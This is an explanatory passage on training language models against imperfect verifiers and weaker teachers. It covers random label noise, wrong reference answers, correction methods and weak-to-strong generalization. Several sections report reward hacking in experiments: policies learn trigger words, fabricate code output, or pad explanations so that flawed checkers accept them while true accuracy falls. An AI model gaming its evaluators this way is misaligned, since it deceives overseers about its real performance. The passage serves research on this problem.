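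rate of change of q = η × q²(1 − q)² × J / σ.

Every factor except J is positive when q is between 0 and 1. If J is positive, however small, q rises toward 1. If J is 0, q has no tendency to move. If J is negative, q falls toward 0.

If a verifier's error rates are both 20%, J is 0.6. When the policy is right 20% of the time, this verifier accepts 32% of its answers, so σ is 0.47 and the advantage gap is 0.6 / 0.47 = 1.3. A perfect verifier would accept 20% of the answers, so σ would be 0.4 and the gap would be 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The policy therefore starts out learning about half as fast with the imperfect verifier. Solving the equation gives the training time needed to reach higher accuracies, in units of 1/η.

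| Accuracy reached, starting from 20% | Perfect verifier | Both error rates 20% | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 8.3 | 15.6 | 1.9 times |
| 99% | 22.7 | 80.7 | 3.6 times |
| 99.9% | 66.2 | 685.5 | 10.4 times |

Rad and colleagues suggest that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice the compute. The table shows that a rule like this works for most of the improvement but greatly underestimates the compute needed for the last few per cent. When nearly every answer is correct, a perfect verifier rejects only the rare wrong ones. The rewards then hardly vary, so σ is small, and dividing by it magnifies each rejection. An imperfect verifier also rejects correct answers at random, which keeps σ large and means that wrong answers make up only a small share of the rejections. The remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives,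 where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t with them.

Swapping the false positive and false negative rates leaves J unchanged but changes σ. False positives slow learning more than false negatives do when the policy is right less than half the time, and less when it is right more than half the time.

The result holds only if the policy gives some correct answers at the start. If q is 0, it never gives a correct answer to reinforce, so even a perfect verifier cannot improve it.

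It also assumes that nothing holds the policy near its starting point. Many training runs include a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on J, so random errors lower it, and longer training does not help. Suppose a developer chooses a penalty under which a perfect verifier takes the policy from 20% to 90%. With the same penalty, the policy stops at 78% if both error rates are 20%, according to Rad and colleagues' equation.

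Finally, the derivation assumes that the error rates stay fixed as the policy changes. If they also change, the equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but the J that a developer measured before training no longer predicts the outcome.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty. They ran unit tests on each program, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs after two passes through the training problems.

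| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In every case, the sign of J predicted whether training improved or worsened the model. Training on a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The results for the two verifiers with a J of 0.3 also differed in the direction the equation predicts for a weak policy. When 12.8% of the policy's answers are correct, the advantage gap is 1.6 for the verifier that wrongly rejects and 0.7 for the one that wrongly accepts.

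In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model gained 5.8 points with a J of 0.7 and 8.0 points with clean rewards. The runs were too short to tell whether the model trained with a J of 0.7 would have caught up.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) inverted the rewards on 40% of maths questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and correct ones did not. This leaves a J of 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for training with clean rewards. When the rewards were inverted on 50% of questions, which makes J 0, the model learned nothing.

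The choice of model probably contributed to this result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which compares models and tasks, offers a partial explanation. It reports that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks they are already good at. Qwen2.5-7B did so on maths, Llama-3.1-8B did not, and neither did on hard logic puzzles. The equation also describes only the average update. Each group contains few answers, so real updates scatter around that average, and a small J weakens the average without removing the scatter. Qwen's rise from under 5% may also come partly from learning to format answers as expected, and MATH-500 is one of the benchmarks that Qwen2.5 models may have seen before.

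Two verifiers with the same J can also have different effects, depending on how their errors are distributed within a group of answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained two models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. They reversed test results with 10% probability in four different ways, all with a J of 0.8. The table shows the models' final scores on 90 other problems, mainly the average share of tests passed.

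| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result for a whole group of answers | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every result for a single answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that affected a whole group at once did the least damage. Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability p, each answer's average advantage is 1 − 2p times its true value, or 80% of it here (p = 0.1), so the answers keep their correct order on average.

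Evaluator errors on individual answers can give equally correct answers different rewards. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct. If the evaluator reverses the rewards for the whole group, every answer gets 0 instead of 1, but the policy still learns nothing from the group because the rewards are equal. If each answer's reward instead has its own 10% chance of being reversed, 57% of such groups contain at least one reversed reward. When exactly one answer gets a 0, its advantage is −2.6 and the others' is +0.4, so training pushes the policy away from a correct answer. A policy that already solves most problems produces many groups in which every answer is correct.

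Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group errors for Qwen3 8B. The score, averaged over two late tests, was within one point of the clean result at error rates up to 20%, two points below it at 30%, and much further below it at 40% and above. Because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. The researchers never reversed the penalty for answers without a code block, so even the noisiest runs received some reliable feedback.

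### Wrong reference answers

Many of the errors in real training data come from the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, a verifier that relies on it makes the same mistake every time the prompt appears, so the errors cannot average out over repeated attempts.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong reference answers taken from the policy's own mistakes. They started from the labels in Shao and colleagues' experiment, where training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers labeled wrong had worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original data listed only one, and in other cases a checker had failed to recognize the listed answer written in a different form.

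Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong references. They trained the same model again on these problems, and it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than a model trained on correct references. As the share of wrong references rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

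The model trained with only wrong references did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in the requested box, so its gain over the starting model probably had little to do with mathematics, even though these losses can look small for such training. It also beat the starting model only when each got a single attempt per problem. With several attempts, it solved fewer problems, by up to 6.1 points.

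J helps to explain why wrong references can do less damage than inverted rewards. On a question with a wrong reference, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts only the wrong answer that matches the reference, so J is minus the share of wrong answers that match. On a question with inverted rewards, J is −1. Zhu and Kang's model lost about three points on MATH-500 when half of the references were wrong, whereas Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing when rewards were inverted on half of the questions, although the two experiments used different models. Wrong references still reduce accuracy because the matching answer is one of the policy's own mistakes, which it often gives. During training, the policy's average reward was 149% higher than with correct references.

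Wrong references are common in practice. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a popular dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%). They trained five models on both versions, and the models were 5 to 12 points less accurate when trained on the original than on the corrected one. The errors came from human annotators, so wrong labels can lower accuracy even when they are not the policy's own mistakes.

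### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can try to remove their effect. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. One replaces the reward r with an unbiased estimate of the true reward. For random errors, this estimate is

(r − false positive rate) / J.

With both error rates at 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33 and a rejected one gets −0.2 / 0.6 = −0.33. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as with a perfect verifier.

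The correction adds no information because it only multiplies the differences between rewards by 1/J. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe it as effectively a change in the learning rate. If J is close to zero, the correction magnifies random variation as well as the signal. GRPO would cancel the correction when dividing by the standard deviation, so the developer has to apply it after that step.

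The other correction adjusts the update and requires only the false negative rate. A developer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

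A related method reweights each advantage according to an assumed error rate. In *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 49% to 54% within 50 steps with an assumed error rate of 10%, while ordinary GRPO levelled off at 51–52%. Assuming a 15% error rate made progress slower but steadier.

These methods depend on errors being random within each class of answer. When Zhu and Kang made half of the reference answers wrong, five modified training algorithms scored about the same as plain GRPO and more than three points below training on clean data. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' second correction, which failed even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. The algorithm cannot work out from an average error rate which questions have wrong reference answers, but re-checking the answers can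 identify them because it adds information that the rewards lack.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can change its behaviour to exploit an evaluator's systematic errors, but it benefits from random errors only by chance. Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an exact checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% in 500 steps. The researchers then introduced errors into the checker and compared the results.

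In a *delay*, the true reward rises more slowly than in clean training but ends up near the same level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict, although Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo also performed worse at the end of training when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, even when a checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so that its false negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector fail. Both then learned arithmetic. But if a checker rejects all answers to one type of question, the policy receives no useful signal on those questions, however it writes its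 answers.

Systematic false positives were more dangerous. Models trained with the checker that accepted near misses plateaued at approximate arithmetic because it received the same reward as exact arithmetic.

In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then work through the sum as usual. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the trigger behind the 0.6% result in the first section, accuracy collapsed because the policy learned to write code it could not run and invent the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

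J does not predict this collapse. The checker never rejected a correct answer, so J was 1 minus the false positive rate and could not fall below zero. By Rad and colleagues' equation, the worst possible result was no progress. However, their two-class model assumes that training can make correct answers more likely as a group. When a policy gets only one sum in five right, training can't directly make it correct, but it can change how often the policy attempts the sum, which earns a reward about one time in five, or writes "python", which always earns one.

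### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word led to a plateau and another to a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They compute each response's advantage using the exact checker and average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1 / number of responses containing t) × Σ true advantage of each such response.

A trigger's conditional advantage is positive when responses with the trigger are better than average and negative when they are worse. Suppose 20% of all responses are correct. A correct response then has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If 30% of the responses with the trigger are correct, its conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only 5% are correct, it is −0.375.

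The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mainly on a phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the policy used it before training.

| Use before training | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | The phrase spreads, then plateau | The phrase dies out, with little effect |

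A rare phrase spreads if its conditional advantage is positive, because the policy learns it along with correct behaviour. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage appear mostly in bad responses, so training on the other responses makes them rarer before the policy can benefit from them.

A checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how good the trained policy will be. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted numbers close to the right answer and halved its range, so that it accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. This is probably because accepting errors in one direction teaches the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate, while accepting them in both directions doesn't favor either.

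With an exact checker used at every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have reached a plateau were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept its trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the exact checker. This is encouraging for developers who can run a slow but reliable check on some of their data, although they would have to know whether to expect a plateau or a collapse before deciding how often to use it.

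### Testing a verifier before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict the outcome from the verifier alone. In their task, a program can check a model's reasons as well as its answer. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role or the tool requested, and the model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features caused the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation names those features and leaves out the rest.

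The researchers then built flawed verifiers of the kinds developers use in practice. Before training, they measured each verifier's *selection error*, which is 1 minus its accuracy on pairs, or the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting half. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier. The model's true reward was 0.73 at the start. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

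| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Checks only whether the features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
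| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The fifth and sixth verifiers in the table did not penalize naming too many features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it named eight features when three determined the decision. One of these runs ended with a reported reward of 0.94 on new cases, while the true reward had fallen to 0.67.

The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage. The model nearly always got the decision right, so all the explanations in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no learning signal. Selection errors affect the policy only if they appear as differences in reward.

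Arunkumar and colleagues found that the damage was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps that produced a learning signal. When this product was the same, the damage was 2.3 times as large for optimistic verifiers, which overrate explanations on average, as for pessimistic ones, which underrate them. An optimistic verifier can reward a bad habit that the policy can repeat, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds rewards for good behaviour.

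Errors that preserved the order of the explanations did little harm. One verifier lacked an access rule, so its scores were much too low, but the policies trained on it reached 0.88 and 0.84, about the same as with the exact verifier. A language model used as a judge had a selection error of 0.09, and the policy trained on it reached 0.87. Before that run, the researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit the judge, but it did not, as the selection error had predicted.

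The random misreadings are harder to reconcile with the idea that random errors only slow learning, because at a misreading rate of 15% the true reward fell below its starting point. One difference is that the verifier had ten chances to misread a feature in each explanation, so it made at least one error on about 80% of them. The effect also depended on the training algorithm. Without a limit on the size of each update, one such run ended at 0.08.

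The researchers fitted the formula for damage after the first set of runs, so only later runs could test it. They repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The verifier that checked whether the features were sufficient did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was clear in seven. But it ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Developers can therefore use the measurement to rank verifiers by risk on this task, but not yet to predict how much a particular verifier will reduce quality.

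### When the more accurate verifier did better

Accuracy on a fixed test has some use. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, built a test of 2,000 responses, half of them correct, each labelled by at least two people. Each verifier sees a response and a reference answer and decides whether they agree. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with five verifiers: the rule-based checker Math-Verify and four language models, whose accuracies on the test were 61.0% (Llama-3.2-3B), 81.1% (Qwen3-1.7B), 92.0% (Qwen3-4B) and 94.8% (gpt-oss-20b).

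Gupta and Joshi report that more accurate language-model judges trained better policies. Judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy, while those that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before training.

This supports the ranking version of the ceiling claim for these judges, but it does not fit the theory of random errors. Half of the test responses are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The judge with 81.1% accuracy has a J of 0.62, which should be more than enough for learning, since Qwen2.5-7B improved with a J of only 0.2 in Lv and colleagues' experiment. The weaker judges' errors must have been systematic, or J must have been much lower on the policy's own responses than on the test. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to bias in how these judges assign rewards. The more accurate judges in this comparison probably also made fewer harmful errors.

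The link between a verifier's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy can weaken when the verifiers are of different kinds. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a language model trained to compare answers, is far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed tests but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The errors of rule-based checkers like Math-Verify are mostly false negatives, which remove some of the training signal but give the policy little to exploit.

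Two judges can also look almost equal on one task and perform very differently on another. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 92.0% and 94.0% on VerifyBench. Plesner and colleagues used models of these sizes from the same family to predict whether programs would pass their unit tests, and trained Qwen3 8B on the predictions. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with the 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with the 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the reported reward kept rising while the true score fell. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is far larger than the two-point gap on VerifyBench would suggest. Comparing an answer with a reference, as judges do on VerifyBench, is much easier than working out what a program will do.

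### Reconciling the results

Plesner and colleagues conclude that an imperfect verifier can be good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Both can be right because they studied different types of error. Gupta and Joshi show that accounting for the type of error resolves most of the apparent contradictions in this literature.

| Type of error | Usual effect on the policy |
|---|---|
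| Random, with J above zero | Slower learning, and a lower endpoint with a KL penalty |
| Wrong references that match the policy's mistakes | Lower accuracy, in step with the share of wrong references |
| Systematic false negatives that the policy can avoid | Slower learning |
| False positives that the policy cannot trigger at will | Inflated rewards, with little change in true accuracy |
| Exploitable false positives | Plateau or collapse |

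Differences in training budget account for some of the remaining disagreement. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, but no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test. Real false negatives can also do damage that a policy doesn't recover from within a fixed budget. In another study, a policy trained with a rule-based checker reached 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a small model reconsidered the checker's rejections.

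A policy cannot always exploit an evaluator's false positives. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, faulty programs that passed weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.2 points. The share of rewards that went to faulty programs did not grow over 800 steps. The tests' weaknesses were specific to particular tasks, so the policy could not learn one trick that worked on all of them.

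Whether a policy learns to exploit an evaluator's error can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. In five of them, the policy found responses that its judge wrongly accepted, and collapsed. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

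## Learning from the labels or examples of a weaker teacher

An evaluator can supply answers for the policy to copy instead of scoring the policy's own. Researchers then call the evaluator a *teacher* and the policy a *student*. Reward models learn this way from people's comparisons, and language models from text by people or other models. A perfect copy would repeat all the teacher's mistakes and be exactly as accurate, so a student can do better only by failing to copy some of those mistakes.

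### Random mistakes in the labels

Suppose each example has a yes-or-no label, and an accident flips each label with probability ρ. Let η(x) be the chance that the true label of input x is "yes". The chance that the noisy label is "yes" is

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)),

which rearranges to

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½).

If ρ is below one half, both sides have the same sign as η(x) − ½. The best prediction of the noisy label is then also the best prediction of the true one, just as the 70% accurate evaluator in the first section could train a perfect policy. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, trace research on this problem back to 1966 and prove a more general version of this result. They also show that if a student's error on noisy labels is ε above the lowest possible, its error on true labels is at most ε / (1 − 2ρ) above the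 lowest possible. With 30% of labels flipped, an excess error of one percentage point on the noisy labels means an excess of at most 2.5 points on the true ones.

The learning method also has to be able to find the best rule. In one simulation by Cannings and colleagues, two overlapping classes made up 90% and 10% of the data, and even the best rule was wrong 7.0% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, two flexible methods still approached that error rate as the data grew, but linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, did not. The flips make the rare class look like 34% of the data and pull the estimated centres of the two classes together. A calculation from this setup gives linear discriminant analysis an error rate of about 8.6% even with unlimited data.

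Unequal flip rates can cause a worse failure. Rad and colleagues' policy improved with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers and never accepted a wrong one. But a student that learns to predict this verifier's most likely verdict will reject everything, because the verifier rejects most correct answers too. A developer who knows the error rates can fix this by having the student accept any answer with at least, say, a 15% chance of passing the verifier. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that without any information about the noise, a student can learn the best rule only when there are two equally common classes.

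When there are many classes, most of the labels can be wrong without changing which rule is best. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the best rule stays the same exactly when the best answer for each input remains its most likely label. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for each correctly labelled one. Only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10 by chance. A neural network trained on this data still recognized 91% of the digits.

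The network needed more correctly labelled images when more of the labels were random. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 with 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with 50 random labels for each correct one. Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong digits more common than others among the labels. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

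### Imitators that beat the people they imitate

People's mistakes can differ enough to cancel out, even though they are not random flips. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the written moves, not the board or the rules. They trained each model on games by players up to a certain rating, then measured the model's own rating over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

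A model that reproduces exactly how often its teachers choose each move performs at their average level, so it can't beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that it needs a low *temperature* to do so, a setting that makes sampling favour the likeliest outputs. A temperature of τ usually means raising each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 40% of players find the best move, while 25%, 20% and 15% choose three worse ones. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 56% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.1. A low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players, but needs only one sample from the model.

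At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on data from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. One passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the first model. If the players count as the evaluators, these results contradict both the skill version and the error-rate version of the ceiling claim.

Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice also rose, from 23% to 30%. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Lowering the temperature acts like a vote among players, which removes blunders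 that few of them would make.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied less in the dataset with stronger players, which fits this explanation. Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote, so it makes play worse in positions where most players make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues say their results show a model removing errors, not finding solutions that human experts could not.

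### Combining what different teachers know

Voting works when every teacher attempts the same questions and makes different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *skill denoising* and describes two other ways a student can surpass every teacher. In *skill selection*, each teacher knows a different subject and writes mostly about it. In *skill generalization*, the student combines facts from several teachers to answer a question that none of them could.

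They tested all three with simulated experts who described a network of facts about fictional people and places, so the models could not have seen the facts before. In the denoising test, each expert was right about a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A small language model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

For skill selection, some experts knew only 1% of the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy still approached 100%, provided that experts wrote much more often about what they knew. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that surpassing both requires the average of

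(quality of a − quality of b) × (share written by a − share written by b)

over all questions to be positive. If a lawyer and a cryptographer each write mostly about their own field, both factors have the same sign on most questions. If they write equally about everything, the second factor is zero and the student only reproduces their average, unless a low temperature helps.

Skill generalization was harder. The test questions needed two facts from different experts, such as the birthplace of a particular film's director. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% correctly, while guessing based on which answers were common got 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it write down the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%, because it then only had to recall two facts that individual experts knew. These routes all rely on knowledge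 that some teacher already has, and the taxonomy doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

A student may also have knowledge from its earlier training that its teacher lacks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a model of the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the future system.

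They first trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* is

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest.

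| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with the weakest teachers and much larger students, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
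| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses |

A student at the level of GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that reinforced the student's own predictions even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helped little, or made results worse, when teacher and student were close in size.

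The third task produces the reward model that RLHF depends on, and plain training worked worst there. Extra training on the responses, without the preference labels, recovered another 10–20% of the gap. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the total recovered to 30–40%, but finding that moment required correct labels. The researchers measured only the accuracy of these reward models and did not train a policy on them.

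The students may have effectively seen the answers already, since the text they learned from contains many similar questions. A test with images partly addresses this concern, because the student had learned from images without any labels. The teacher, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The student was right 64.2% of the time after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy the student reached with correct labels.

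These results are stronger evidence against the recognition version of the ceiling claim than the coin-toss rewards were. To beat its teacher, a student has to answer correctly some questions that the teacher gets wrong, even though the teacher's labels mark those answers as errors. Students still beat their teachers in almost every setting that Burns and colleagues tried. The recognition version can still hold for a policy trained until it fully matches its evaluator's preferences, but not for a student that learns the general task from the teacher's correct labels and stops training before it learns the mistakes.

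How long a student avoids copying its teacher's mistakes depends on how easy those mistakes are to learn. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. They trained simple classifiers on science questions, using features from a language model. When the teacher used some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the teacher's errors and improved little on its labels. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random to match that teacher's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than the labels it learned from.

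In the most extreme test, each question included the teacher's verdict as a stated opinion, which made copying the teacher effortless. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. This matters for the problem the experiment was meant to represent, because future models trained on large amounts of human writing may predict very well what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes.

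### Which errors a student drops

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show mathematically how a student can drop some of its teacher's errors. They consider numerical predictions and measure error by the average squared difference. Their result is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The student therefore improves by at least the amount by which it fails to copy the teacher.

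The proof is geometric, with each possible set of predictions as a point and the average squared difference between two sets as the squared distance between them. The trained student is the point closest to the teacher among those it can represent. If the points it can represent form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and include the truth, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, so the student's mean squared error is at most the teacher's minus the average squared difference between their predictions.

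Suppose a teacher estimates house prices in thousands of pounds, and the true price depends only on floor area. The teacher makes two errors, which add together. One makes its estimates 1 too high for odd-numbered houses and 1 too low for even-numbered ones. The other makes them 2 too high for houses with red doors and 2 too low for the rest. If half the houses are odd-numbered, half have red doors, and the two features are unrelated, the total error is equally often 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the teacher's mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The table shows what students learn from unlimited examples labelled by this teacher.

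| What the student can use | Misfit | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area only | 5 | 0 |
| Floor area and house number | 4 | 1 |
| Floor area and door colour | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 0 | 5 |

The first student cannot represent either error, so it learns the correct rule from a teacher that is always wrong. The last student can represent everything, so it copies the teacher perfectly, errors included. Greater flexibility is therefore not an advantage in itself. Charikar and colleagues argue that a student is strong when it has a good representation of the data, in which the truth is easy to express and the teacher's mistakes are not. In one simulation, they gave the models very little data for learning representations. Two-layer networks then learned better representations than eight-layer networks, so the smaller networks were effectively the strong models.

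A developer can measure the misfit between student and teacher without knowing any correct answers, but a large misfit does not always mean that the student has outperformed its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues instead had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit was about as large as the student's loss of accuracy. A developer who sees only a large misfit cannot tell whether the student is better or worse.

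The researchers also tested the formula on real data about molecules. Eight small models each taught a copy of the same larger model to predict a physical property, and the researchers picked the student with the lowest value of teacher's error minus misfit. That student was the most accurate of the eight. But its error was 1.07, above the formula's upper limit of 0.90, and the other seven students also exceeded their limits. The simple formula assumes that the larger model can represent the truth exactly, which it probably could not do here. Using the formula also requires correct answers, to calculate the teacher's error.

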